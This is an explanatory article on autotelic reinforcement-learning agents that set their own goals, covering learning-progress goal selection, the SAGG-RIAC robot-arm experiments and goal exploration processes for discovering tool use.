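# Agents that set their own goals and practise where they improve fastest

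## What it means for an agent to set goals and follow its own progress

An autotelic agent is a learning program that generates its own goals, chooses among them, tries to reach them and judges for itself whether it has. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the name for agents that come out of reinforcement learning and developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how children learn.

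The practical reason to let agents set their own goals is that specifying tasks takes a lot of work. For most learning robots, an engineer chooses the tasks and writes down how to score each one. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, accepted that this might be all right for one or two tasks. But a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually manage thousands, and hand-writing a reward and a graded series of exercises for each is not practical. People are also poor judges of which exercises will be easy for a given robot. An agent that picks its own goals avoids much of this work, but it needs a rule for picking them, such as practising the goals on which its competence is changing fastest.

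### Reinforcement learning with many goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (say, the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a box), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, a function from states to actions that is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to a cut-off. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. In the standard set-up, the designer supplies a single reward function, which defines a single task.

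Researchers extend an agent from one task to many by making the goal a variable. Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact parameter that identifies the goal and $R_g$ is a function that scores how well the agent's behaviour achieved it. For a robot arm with a box, the parameter might be three coordinates, and the function might return a success whenever the box is within a few centimetres of them. The parameter can also be an image, or a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". A sentence is harder to score, because the function has to determine whether it is true of what happened. The goal space is the set of goals an agent can choose from, such as every position the arm could move the box to.

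A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input along with the observation. A robot arm in the same position, with the same box in front of it, can therefore move left or right depending on the goal. The idea of one agent for many goals goes back to Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. According to Colas and colleagues, early systems kept a separate policy for each goal, and in 2015 Tom Schaul and co-workers replaced these with one network that covered the whole goal space and generalised well to new goals.

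Sharing a network does not solve the problem of rare success. If the only reward is for getting the box exactly to its target, an untrained agent fails every time and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain their remedy with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, and not that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight relabelling uses this extra information. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it happened to achieve, and recalculates the reward for the second goal. The relabelled steps are valid data because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the physics. The method requires a learning algorithm that can use data from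 behaviour other than that of the policy being trained.

A toy problem shows the effect of relabelling. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent searching at random never sees a reward other than −1. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states do not help, because the agent already sees plenty of variety and there are too many states to search. A deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, solved the problem up to 13 bits without relabelling and easily up to 50 bits with it.

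*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions that limit where the technique applies: each goal has a binary reward, and some function maps every state to the one goal that state achieves. A goal that specifies a box's position satisfies both. Goals in ordinary language often break the second, because many sentences can be true of the same scene.

### The autotelic loop

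Nothing so far makes an agent autotelic. In the robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues the target positions came from a random draw that the experimenters had set up. An autotelic agent does the drawing itself, and adjusts the draw as it learns. Its training repeats five steps:

1. Generate a goal. The agent observes the starting state, and its goal chooser picks a goal from the goal space.
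2. Attempt it. The goal-conditioned policy acts until the episode ends, and the agent stores what happened.
3. Score the attempt. The agent applies the goal's own scoring function. No reward comes from outside.
4. Update the policy. The agent takes a batch of stored steps, relabels some of them in hindsight, computes their rewards and runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.
5. Update the goal chooser. The latest results change how likely each goal is to come up next.

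Over many rounds, the last step produces an automatic curriculum, an order of practice that no designer set in advance. Roboticists used the same general scheme, called goal exploration processes, before deep reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

Agents vary a lot in how much of this they do for themselves. An agent could learn how to represent goals, which goals are valid, how to score them and how to choose among them. Colas and colleagues call any agent that chooses its own goals autotelic, even if engineers supply everything else, and in most of the systems they survey, engineers do supply the goal space and the scoring. Whether a system is autotelic also depends on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a game-playing system from 2020, selects at the start of each training episode how to weigh outside reward against a curiosity bonus. Its designers never mention goals,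 but it is autotelic if one treats the weight as a goal and counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. One can therefore learn little about a system's independence from the label alone, and it is better to ask which parts the engineers wrote.

Autotelic agents are also hard to evaluate because they have no assigned task. Researchers use proxies instead. Some measure how much of the environment the agent visited, while others test it on goals it never trained on, or give it an outside task afterwards and measure how fast it learns. Tests on held-out goals favour the skills the experimenter thought relevant, so an agent could learn many skills that nobody thought to test and still score badly.

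### Knowledge and competence

Intrinsic motivation is the internal signal that steers an agent when no outside reward does. Oudeyer and Kaplan set out a formal typology of these signals in *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) and revised it in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008). Two families of signals in that typology are relevant here.

Knowledge-based motivation compares what happens with what the agent expected. Novelty-seeking is usually knowledge-based: the agent goes where states are rare or where its predictions fail. Competence-based motivation measures how close the agent came to reaching a goal it set itself. It comes from psychological theories of mastery and control, including Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) ranks among the most influential accounts of human motivation.

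The two can differ because predicting a thing and controlling it are different abilities. A sailor can know the time of high tide to the minute but has no way of changing it, while most cyclists can stay upright without being able to say what the bicycle will do next. Oudeyer and Kaplan make the same point about robots, and conclude that the two kinds of motivation may often produce very different behaviour. The difference is clearest with distractors, which are parts of the environment that change or can be observed but that the agent cannot control, such as leaves moving in the wind. The leaves keep producing prediction errors, so a robot that seeks out such errors could watch them indefinitely. A robot whose goal is to move a leaf to a certain spot will fail if it cannot touch the leaf.

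The distinction between knowledge and competence is separate from the one between novelty and progress. An agent can seek novelty among its goals, and Colas and colleagues describe several agents that estimate how densely they have covered the goal space and then favour the sparse areas. An agent can also follow its progress in prediction, which is where the idea of following progress started.

### From better predictions to better control

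Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a system of four networks that learned to maximise the expected rate of change in the reliability of its own predictions. He tested it in an artificial environment with random elements. His earlier principle, which he later dated to 1990, rewarded a controller for the prediction errors themselves. The change matters because prediction errors about pure noise stay large however long the agent watches. An agent rewarded for error therefore keeps earning reward from noise, while one rewarded for improvement soon stops.

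Improvement is hard to measure. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner considered several ways to measure it in real robots. A robot that maximises prediction error might run into a wall over and over, since it cannot predict the bounce. Rewarding the robot when its average error falls from one moment to the next fails as soon as it has more than one thing to do. If it turns from leaves blowing in the wind to a blank white wall, its error drops sharply and it gets a large reward without having learned anything. Schmidhuber's method avoided this by comparing the error on one situation just before and just after learning from it. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that the result of a single experience depends too much on chance, and that the method fails for learners that memorise an example in one go.

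Their own algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, splits the space of situations and actions into regions as the robot gains experience. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Learning progress is how far a region's average error, taken over about 25 predictions, has fallen from its value about 15 predictions earlier. The robot takes the action it expects to bring the most progress. On a baby's play mat with objects to handle, a physical robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved to harder things, and avoided situations with nothing to learn. The situations that attract the robot keep changing because those it has learned to predict yield no further progress.

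Oudeyer and Kaplan extended this idea from prediction to goals, measuring a goal's interest by how much the agent sees itself improve over repeated attempts. One attraction of this measure was that nobody has to specify in advance how hard a good challenge should be. Psychologists had long held that people enjoy moderately difficult tasks, but a programmer who wants to copy this preference directly must set upper and lower difficulty thresholds by hand, and such thresholds are fragile. They noted that hardly anyone had explored competence-based models at the time.

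### Competence, learning progress and absolute learning progress

Competence is how well the agent currently achieves a goal. Where attempts simply succeed or fail, it is the success rate over the last *n* attempts:

$$C_t(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} s_i(g)$$

Here $s_i(g)$ is 1 if attempt number *i* at goal *g* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *t* counts attempts at that goal alone. Where success is a matter of degree, $s_i(g)$ can be the negative of the distance between outcome and target, so that higher is still better. Learning progress (LP) is the change in competence from one window of practice to the next, and absolute learning progress (ALP) is the size of that change whatever its sign:

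$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-n}(g), \qquad ALP_t(g) = \lvert LP_t(g) \rvert$$

(Oudeyer and Kaplan subtract the other way round, because they measure competence as a distance, which falls as the agent improves.)

The goal chooser turns these numbers into probabilities. A common precaution is to reserve a share ε of the choices for a uniform draw over all *N* goals and to distribute the rest in proportion to ALP:

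$$p(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{ALP(g)}{\sum_{g'} ALP(g')}$$

A hypothetical agent has four goals, windows of 20 attempts and ε = 0.2. It has nearly mastered goal A, is improving at B, cannot achieve C and is getting worse at D.

| Goal | Success rate, previous 20 attempts | Success rate, latest 20 attempts | LP | ALP | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
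| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The ALP values add up to 0.40. Goal B therefore gets 0.25/0.40 of the 80% share, which is 0.50, plus 0.05 from the uniform draw. D gets 0.30 plus 0.05. The mastered goal and the impossible one both have an ALP of zero, so each gets only the uniform 5%. The uniform draw is included because C may become possible if the agent acquires some other skill. The agent would be slow to discover this, since at 5% it needs about 400 attempts across all goals to collect 20 new ones at C.

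The absolute value is needed for goals like D, whose LP is −0.15. A probability cannot be negative, so an agent using plain LP would have to treat that value as zero or close to it. B would then take the whole 80% share and reach 0.85, while D would drop to 0.05, level with the impossible goal, just when the agent needed to practise it. The agent would keep losing the skill until an occasional uniform draw happened to produce an improvement. Such losses are a common risk when one network serves every goal, since training on B can overwrite what the network learned for D. Colas and colleagues write that ALP lets agents focus again on goals where performance has dropped, whether through forgetting or a change in the world.

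Taking the absolute value makes the measure more sensitive to chance. Suppose the agent has a fifth goal, calling a coin toss. Its true success rate is one half and will never change. Intermediate-difficulty selection, which favours goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always, would permanently rank the coin toss near the top. Colas and colleagues recommend estimating learning progress to help avoid this problem. But two windows of 20 tosses differ by 2.5 successes on average through luck alone, which gives the coin toss a typical ALP of about 0.125. That is not far below D's 0.15, and D's drop of three successes could itself be luck. Chance rises and falls cancel out over time in plain LP, but they all count as progress in ALP. Longer windows reduce the noise but make the estimate slower to respond to real change.

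### Three senses of persistence

People who ask whether an agent's goals persist may have quite different things in mind.

Persistence within an attempt means keeping the chosen goal until the agent reaches it or the attempt ends. A commuter persists in this sense by working on one crossword until the grid is full or the train arrives. Andrychowicz and colleagues fix the goal for the whole episode, so their agent always persists in this sense.

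Persistence across practice means continuing to choose a goal, or returning to it, over the course of training. For example, a pianist might play the same sonata most weeks for a year, or take it up again after noticing that she can no longer play the slow movement well.

A drive persists if its motivating signal still directs the agent's behaviour late in training. The agent's particular goals can all change in the meantime. For example, a climber may after twenty years still plan his weekends around what he is getting better at, even if he no longer climbs any of the routes he began with.

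The eight cases that follow are best read with all three senses in mind, because evidence for one sense is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

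## A robot arm that chooses where to reach: SAGG-RIAC, 2013

SAGG-RIAC lets a robot choose its own targets, such as points to reach for, and practise where its competence is changing fastest. Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) described it in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, which appeared in print in 2013. They built it from Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (RIAC), a refinement of the earlier algorithm that followed progress in prediction. SAGG stands for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation. SAGG-RIAC chooses outcomes and then looks for motor commands that produce them, whereas RIAC chose the commands directly.

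### One hand position, many postures

A forward model predicts where the hand will go when the joints move in a certain way. An inverse model gives the joint movements that bring the hand to a given point. The inverse model is harder to learn because an arm with 15 joints moving in a plane can reach most points in infinitely many postures. One posture might bend to the left and another to the right, and both put the hand on a cup, but the average of the two can miss the cup, so a learner that averages its successful examples will often be wrong.

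Learning many postures for each point also wastes practice. A robot that explores motor commands may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer add that RIAC worked only up to about nine or ten control dimensions, because it needs a certain density of samples everywhere before it can compare areas. The space of hand positions has two or three dimensions however many joints the arm has, and a robot exploring it needs only one good posture per point.

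The simplest way to explore is motor babbling, in which the robot tries random motor commands. *Goal-related feedback guides motor exploration and redundancy resolution* traces the idea to Jean Piaget's view that infants first move at random and only later act with purpose. In *Diversity-Driven Selection of Exploration Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Benureau and Oudeyer (2015) tried motor babbling on a simulated two-dimensional arm, one metre long with 20 joints. Most random joint settings fold the arm and leave the hand near the base, so the hand rarely reached the edge of its range.

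Random goal babbling did much better on the same arm. At each step, the program draws a random point, finds the past attempt that ended closest to it, changes that attempt's joint angles slightly and tries the new angles. With changes of up to 15° per joint, 5,000 attempts covered the reachable area well. With a limit of 0.3°, the hand stayed in tight clusters, and with a limit of 150°, the method was only slightly better than motor babbling.

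*Behavioral Diversity Generation in Autonomous Exploration through Reuse of Past Experience* (2016) explains why random goals help. Most of them lie further out than the arm has reached so far, so the program keeps picking and varying its most stretched postures, and the arm gradually straightens. The method can also get stuck if an early posture contains a loop, because pulling the hand outwards tightens the loop instead of undoing it, and the arm never reaches its full span.

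### How the robot attempts a goal

SAGG-RIAC works on two time scales. The upper level chooses a goal, and the lower level makes many small movements to try to reach it. Almost any learning method can serve as the lower level, and Baranes and Oudeyer used a simple one for the arm.

The arm looks up stored movements made near its current posture and fits a linear relation between small joint changes and small hand movements. It then inverts that relation to find the joint changes for a step towards the goal. Using only nearby postures avoids the averaging problem. If a step ends too far from where it should have, the arm makes a number of small random movements around its current posture (20 in most of the experiments) to gather better data before continuing. The attempt ends when the hand reaches the goal or has moved one and a half times the direct distance from its starting point to the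 goal.

The robot then scores the attempt. If $y_{start}$ is where the hand began, $y_g$ the goal, $y_f$ where the hand finished and *D* the distance between two points, the arm's competence is

$$\Gamma = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{start}, y_g)}$$

A hand that starts 20 cm from its goal and stops 5 cm short scores −0.25. It scores 0 if it stops within a small tolerance of the goal, and −1 if it finishes further away than it started.

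Two additions give the upper level more scores. The arm tries five intermediate points on the way to each goal and scores those too. In most of the arm experiments, every position the hand passes through also counts as a goal reached perfectly, much as hindsight relabelling later treated accidental outcomes as successes.

### How it chooses the next goal

In a continuous space, the robot almost never attempts exactly the same goal twice, so it cannot measure progress on single goals. SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space into rectangular regions and pools the attempts within each. The interest of a region compares the older and newer halves of its last ζ attempts. If the region has had *k* attempts so far,

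$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{j=k-\zeta+1}^{k-\zeta/2}\Gamma_j \;-\; \sum_{j=k-\zeta/2+1}^{k}\Gamma_j\right|$$

This is half the absolute learning progress defined earlier, measured for a region instead of a goal. For example, with a window of 20, a region where average competence rose from −0.6 to −0.3 has an interest of 0.15, and so does a region where it fell by the same amount.

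Training starts with random goals in a single region that covers the whole space. When a region has collected a set number of attempts (50 for the arm), the program splits it in two. It draws several random candidates, each of which cuts the region at some value along one axis, and keeps the candidate that maximises

$$n_1 \, n_2 \, \lvert \text{interest}_1 - \text{interest}_2 \rvert$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of past attempts on the two sides. The last factor favours cuts that separate fast-changing areas from static ones. The first two keep the program from slicing off a sliver with a handful of attempts in it, whose interest would be mostly noise.

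Once there are at least two regions, the program picks each goal in one of three ways, typically in these proportions:

- 70% of the time, it picks a region with probability proportional to its interest, after subtracting the lowest interest of any region, and then draws a random goal inside it.
- 20% of the time, it draws a goal uniformly from the whole space.
- 10% of the time, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to the attempt there that had the lowest competence.

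Because of the subtraction, the first and third rules never choose the least interesting region, so the robot returns to it only through uniform draws. These draws waste attempts when most of the space is out of reach. In one of the main arm experiments, about 91% of the space was unreachable, so the uniform draws alone sent roughly 18% of all goals to places the arm could not go.

### Goals against motor commands, and progress against chance

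Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC with up to three alternatives: one that picked goals at random, one that picked motor commands at random, and the original RIAC, which picked motor commands by progress in prediction. Comparing random goals with random motor commands shows the value of having goals at all, while comparing SAGG-RIAC with random goals shows what choosing them by progress adds. They scored each method by how far, on average, the robot missed a separate set of test goals, with 100 each for the arm and the quadruped.

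| Robot | Random goals against random motor commands | SAGG-RIAC against random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 15 joints, most goals reachable | Better | Better, both in speed and in final error |
| Arm, 7 joints, under a ninth of the space reachable | Worse for much of training, level by the end | Better |
| Arm, 15 or 30 joints, under a ninth reachable | Better | Better |
| Walking quadruped, under 1/25 reachable | Better by 10,000 trials | Better from about 1,000 trials |
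| Arm with fishing rod, about a tenth reachable | No comparison | No comparison |

The arms were simulated, and most of the comparisons averaged 15 runs. With 7 joints, random motor commands are enough to find most hand positions, while an arm given random goals makes most of its attempts at points it cannot reach. With 15 or 30 joints, random commands are so inefficient that even badly chosen goals work better. These arms trained for 200,000 small movements. For 15 joints, Baranes and Oudeyer report that SAGG-RIAC's final advantage was significant (*p* = 0.002).

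The first row may overstate the value of goals. The experimenters reset the arm to its rest position at intervals that depended on the size of the goal space. The two methods without goals did better when the space was larger and resets were less frequent, so some of their deficit in the small space is due to frequent resets. RIAC also did worse than random motor commands in the small space, so following progress did not help when the robot followed it through a space of 30 dimensions.

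The quadruped had 12 joints, each swinging rhythmically. The robot set 24 numbers (an amplitude and a phase for every joint), walked for a fixed time and recorded where it ended up and which way it faced. Here the wider range of movement came mostly from how goals were chosen. Random goals extended the range only slightly beyond what random commands achieved, whereas SAGG-RIAC almost doubled it along the forward axis and up to tripled it sideways. Few random commands make this robot move sideways, but a learner that returns to areas where it is making progress can build on the ones that do.

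In the fishing experiment, a four-jointed arm flicked a rod with a flexible line, and the outcome was where the float touched the water. The system would be very hard to model by hand, since small changes in the movement can send the float somewhere else. After 1,000 casts that hit the water, SAGG-RIAC was significantly more accurate than random motor commands over ten runs. It also reached a large part of the water that random commands had missed. But Baranes and Oudeyer did not test random goals in this experiment, so the improvement could come entirely from having goals, rather than from choosing them by progress.

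None of these comparisons includes another sensible way of choosing goals, such as picking those of intermediate difficulty. They show that SAGG-RIAC beats chance, but not that learning progress is the best signal to follow. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared choosing goals by learning progress with choosing goals of intermediate difficulty, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to chosen points. The learning curves were very similar, although measuring progress took extra attempts.

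### When the robot leaves a region and when it returns

The robot loses interest in a region once its competence there stops changing, as with the mastered and impossible goals in the earlier example. Finding the limits of its reach this way takes time. The 15-joint arm, which was 50 units long in a goal space of 150 by 300, first set goals close to its rest position, then aimed almost entirely at places it could not reach. Baranes and Oudeyer attribute this to crude early splits, which produced large regions that were unreachable except for thin strips at their edges. Successes in the strips gave those regions a high average competence at first. As the robot drew more goals from the rest of each region, it failed more often and the average fell. The formula takes the absolute value of the change in competence, so the fall counted as interest even though the robot had not lost any skill.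 The extra failures let the program place its splits more accurately, and for most of the remaining practice the arm set goals within its reach, moving outwards from the rest position and later towards its own base.

A physical arm with eight joints went through a similar sequence. Its cheap motors had an average error of 20% on each movement, and its overhead camera viewed an area more than three times the size of what the arm could reach. After 57 goals it was practising mostly within reach, and it kept alternating between areas there until the run ended at 10,000 small movements. Near the end it returned to a central area it had practised before. Baranes and Oudeyer explain that motor noise had kept competence there low, and that it began to rise again as the robot's learning generalised better. The run wasn't compared with another method, so it shows that a real robot returns to earlier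 areas but not that doing so improves learning.

That return followed an improvement, but the absolute value should also bring the robot back after a loss, such as a broken limb. Baranes and Oudeyer did not damage a robot to test this. The fishing robot did get slightly worse after about 6,000 casts. It had discovered new movements that sent the float to places it could already hit, and its inverse model briefly confused them with the old ones. The published result is an average error over the test goals, so we cannot tell whether the loss drew the robot back to the affected places.

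Unreachable goals are also a problem when engineers set a robot's goals in advance. *Local Online Motor Babbling* (2019) describes an arm driven by 24 artificial muscles. The experimenters sampled positions from 2,000 random postures and drew a convex outline around them to define the goal space. The area the arm could reach was not convex, so some goals inside the outline were impossible and could mislead the learning. The paper suggests that the robot could find the true boundary by splitting the goal space into regions and tracking its progress in each.

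### Larger spaces and more dimensions

SAGG-RIAC can ignore unreachable areas only after it has sampled them. When the goal space was at least 100 times the size of the reachable area, the robot spent too many movements on each unreachable goal under the original time limit, so Baranes and Oudeyer also stopped attempts that were getting no closer to the goal. With that change, SAGG-RIAC overtook random motor commands after about 10,000 small movements. In the even larger spaces they tried, up to about 900 times the reachable area, random motor commands did better. They concluded that a person has to set at least rough limits on the robot's goal space.

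The problem grows much faster as dimensions are added. Each split cuts along one axis, so halving the space along every axis gives 4 regions in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. With a window of 20 attempts, measuring the interest of all 1,024 regions once would take more than 20,000 attempts, and each region would still span half the range of every variable. The reachable share of the space usually shrinks as well. In a test world built by Florensa and colleagues, the agent could reach 20% of a two-dimensional space, and each added dimension cut that share to 6% of its previous value.

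Cuts along one axis also fit many boundaries poorly. The edge of an arm's reach is curved, so the program can only approximate it with a staircase of small boxes. If progress depends on a combination of variables, for example on whether two objects are close together, there may be no single cut that separates the promising goals from the rest.

When Florensa and colleagues re-implemented SAGG-RIAC for their four-legged robot, the program increasingly favoured areas it had already split many times, which slowed its expansion into new ones even with two-dimensional goals. The selection rule makes this likely because it doesn't account for a region's size. Ten small regions with an interest of 0.1 each attract as many goals as one large region with an interest of 1, and small regions build up wherever the robot has already practised. The re-implementation trained a neural network instead of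 using the original lookup of stored movements, so the bias may have been weaker in the 2013 system. The later benchmark that introduced ALP-GMM also used RIAC's splitting as a baseline.

Baranes and Oudeyer acknowledged that their method needs a small goal space, which an engineer had supplied in all their experiments. *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011) had already combined SAGG-RIAC with human demonstrations, which can show a robot which parts of a large space are reachable. Baranes and Oudeyer also proposed giving the robot several small goal spaces and letting it choose among them by its progress in each. Later work used this approach with a humanoid robot and a set of tools.

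## A humanoid robot that discovers tool use: goal exploration processes

An intrinsically motivated goal exploration process (IMGEP) is a general design for agents that generate their own goals and reuse the results of each attempt in later ones. SAGG-RIAC is an early example. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) defined the design and used it to let a humanoid robot discover that it could move some objects using others. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) described a smaller version of the robot experiment in a preprint with the same title.

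Tool use tests a robot differently from reaching because the skills depend on one another. The robot can hit a ball only after finding the joystick that controls the ball's surroundings, and it finds the joystick by moving its hand. A rule for choosing goals therefore has to keep the robot practising with one object long enough to find the next.

### Goals that score a whole movement

An IMGEP defines a goal as a function $f_g(\tau)$, where the vector *g* holds the goal's parameters and τ is a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in one trial. The function returns a score called the fitness. The simplest fitness is the negative distance between an object's final position and a target, but the function can also account for speed, energy or the object's path.

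In their preprint, Forestier and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that can push a ball around a walled room. If $d_1$ is how far and in which direction the ball moved, $d_2$ the robot's smallest distance from the walls and $d_3$ the energy it used, the fitness could be

$$f_g(\tau) = \alpha\, e^{-\lVert d_g - d_1\rVert^2} + \beta\, d_2 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, e^{-d_3^2}$$

The goal's parameters are the target displacement $d_g$ and the weights α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the robot only has to move the ball by the right amount. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, it has to save energy as well. With α = 0 and β = 1, it can ignore the ball but has to keep away from the walls.

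The agent computes the fitness itself, so it can score any past trial against any goal. Hindsight relabelling does this after an episode to produce training data for a network. An IMGEP also does it before acting. When the agent has a new goal, it searches its past trials for the one that would have scored best and starts from that trial.

Two loops run in parallel. The exploration loop chooses a goal, carries out a trial, scores it, calculates an intrinsic reward such as learning progress, and updates the agent's memory and its goal chooser. It has to learn from each trial immediately, so speed matters more than precision. The exploitation loop trains a second policy on all the data collected so far. People would use this policy after training, and it can rely on slower methods that generalise better, such as a deep neural network. In their experiments, Forestier and colleagues used a very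 simple exploitation loop, whose policy was the exploration policy with the random variation switched off.

### Active Model Babbling

Active Model Babbling (AMB) is the version of the design that Forestier and colleagues tested most closely. *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use* (Forestier and Oudeyer, 2016) used an earlier form with a simulated arm whose goal space had 93 dimensions. SAGG-RIAC's regions are impractical in such a space, because halving every axis just once would produce about $10^{28}$ of them. Forestier and Oudeyer instead divided the space by object, so that each object has its own small goal space and the agent keeps one measure of progress for each.

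A trial in AMB has five steps:

1. Choose an object, mostly by learning progress.
2. Draw a random goal for that object, such as a place to move it to.
3. Find the stored trial that came closest to this goal from a similar starting situation.
4. Change the movement slightly and carry it out.
5. Store what happened to every object, including those that the goal did not concern.

The third step looks up a stored trial with a nearest-neighbour search instead of using the trained network of a goal-conditioned policy. If the arm picked up a stick and knocked a toy with it, that one trial may be the best starting point for separate goals involving the hand, the stick and the toy.

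In the fourth step, a random change can easily ruin a useful movement. To drag a toy with a stick, the arm must first grasp the stick, and if its approach changes slightly, the gripper may miss. AMB therefore finds the moment in the stored trial when the chosen object started to move. It leaves the movement unchanged up to that moment and adds random noise only to the rest. For a stick goal, the arm repeats its approach and grasp, then tries something new with the stick in its grip. For a toy goal, it repeats everything until the toy began to move. Forestier and colleagues call this a stepping-stone preserving mutation.

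To measure progress, AMB leaves out the random noise in 20% of trials. The other 80% are deliberate variations and say less about what the agent can already do. After a noise-free trial τ at goal *g*, the agent finds the trial τ′ in which it pursued the most similar earlier goal, and calculates

$$r = f_g(\tau) - f_g(\tau')$$

Fitness here is the negative distance from the target, divided by the largest distance possible for that object. If the stick ended 0.3 from the current target in the earlier trial and 0.1 from it now, progress is 0.2. Progress compares both trials with the current goal, so it is exactly zero for an object that never moves. In the 2016 version, Forestier and Oudeyer compared each outcome with the goal the agent was pursuing in that trial, so an agent could seem to improve at moving a fixed object just because its latest goal was closer to the object.

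A bandit algorithm then divides the practice among the objects. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they can only learn by trying them. This one keeps a running average of progress for each object. It picks an object uniformly at random 20% of the time, and otherwise picks each object with probability proportional to its average progress.

On the physical robot, Forestier and colleagues used a flatter rule for the 80%. Objects without positive progress got a weight of zero, and each of the others got the exponential of its share of the total progress. If no object's average is negative, these exponential weights all lie between 1 and about 2.7. In that case, the robot was less than three times as likely to choose the object with the fastest progress as one with hardly any, so its choices followed progress only loosely.

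Random Model Babbling (RMB) is the same algorithm with every object equally likely. Comparing the two shows what learning progress adds.

### Sticks, a Minecraft course and two joysticks

The simplest of the three test environments is a two-dimensional simulation. An arm with three joints and a gripper can pick up two sticks, one with a magnet at the end and the other with Velcro. Each stick can drag toys of the matching kind that the hand can't reach. There are three toys of each kind, but only one of each is close enough for its stick to reach. A cat and a dog wander at random, and four black squares never move. The agent can control only five of the 15 objects, counting the hand. Every object returns to its starting position after each trial, and a run lasts 100,000 trials.

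The second environment is a course in the video game Minecraft. The agent has ten seconds per episode to get past some water holes, pick up a pickaxe, break through diamond blocks and reach a cart on rails. To get the cart up the slope at either end of the track, the agent has to keep pushing it as it rolls, because running into it at full speed is not enough. The course also has a useless shovel that the agent can pick up and three flowers that it cannot move. A neural network with 1,411 parameters controls the agent. AMB varies these parameters at random and stores the versions, whereas most systems would train the network. Each run lasts 40,000 episodes.

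The third environment is physical, and the learner is a Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid upper body with a hook on its left arm and two joysticks within reach. The right joystick steers a toy robot, called a Poppy Ergo, which can hit a tennis ball around a sloping arena, while the left joystick controls nothing. The ball lights up a ring of LEDs when it moves fast and sets off a sound when it touches the edge of the arena.

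The robot can control seven objects, counting the light and sound: the hand, the two joysticks, the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound. Another eight are distractors, of which two are robots that move independently and six never move, including the learner's disabled right hand. Describing all 15 objects at one moment takes 31 numbers, and each movement is described at ten moments, for a total of 310 dimensions. Each movement depends on 20 numbers, five for each of the arm's four joints. A run lasts 20,000 movements, and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, can handle the learning.

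Engineers supplied the list of objects and the system that tracks them, but they did not mark any object as a tool, so a joystick is listed as an object just like a lamp.

### From hand to tool to toy

Forestier and colleagues counted how often an agent moved one object while practising another.

| Environment | Object the agent was practising | Object it moved | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
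| Sticks and toys | Hand | Magnet stick | 1.5% |
| Sticks and toys | Magnet stick | Magnetic toy | 0.1% |
| Minecraft | Its own position | Pickaxe | about 10% |
| Minecraft | Pickaxe | Diamond blocks | about 1% |
| Minecraft | Diamond blocks | Cart | about 8% |
| Robot | Left joystick | Right joystick | 3.3% |
| Robot | Right joystick | Toy robot | 23% |

An agent that practises with the stick will eventually touch the toy. The chance is 0.1% per trial, so this takes about 1,000 trials with stick goals. An agent that practises only with its hand almost never touches the toy, because it rarely picks up the stick and has no reason to keep using it. Random movements are even less effective. In Minecraft, an agent moving at random found the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes.

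The first link, from hand to joystick, is less clear on the physical robot. Random movements hit the left joystick in 2.9% of trials, but movements aimed at hand goals hit it in only 0.2%. So setting goals for an easier object is not always the quickest way to find the next one.

These numbers also show why practising only the target fails. Suppose an engineer gives the agent only goals for the toy. Until the toy moves, every trial in memory ends with it in the same place, so all the trials are equally far from any given goal. A movement that picked up the stick and just missed the toy scores no better than one that swung the arm the other way, so the agent can't tell which movement to refine. With goals for the stick, the near miss would count as a success and the agent could repeat it.

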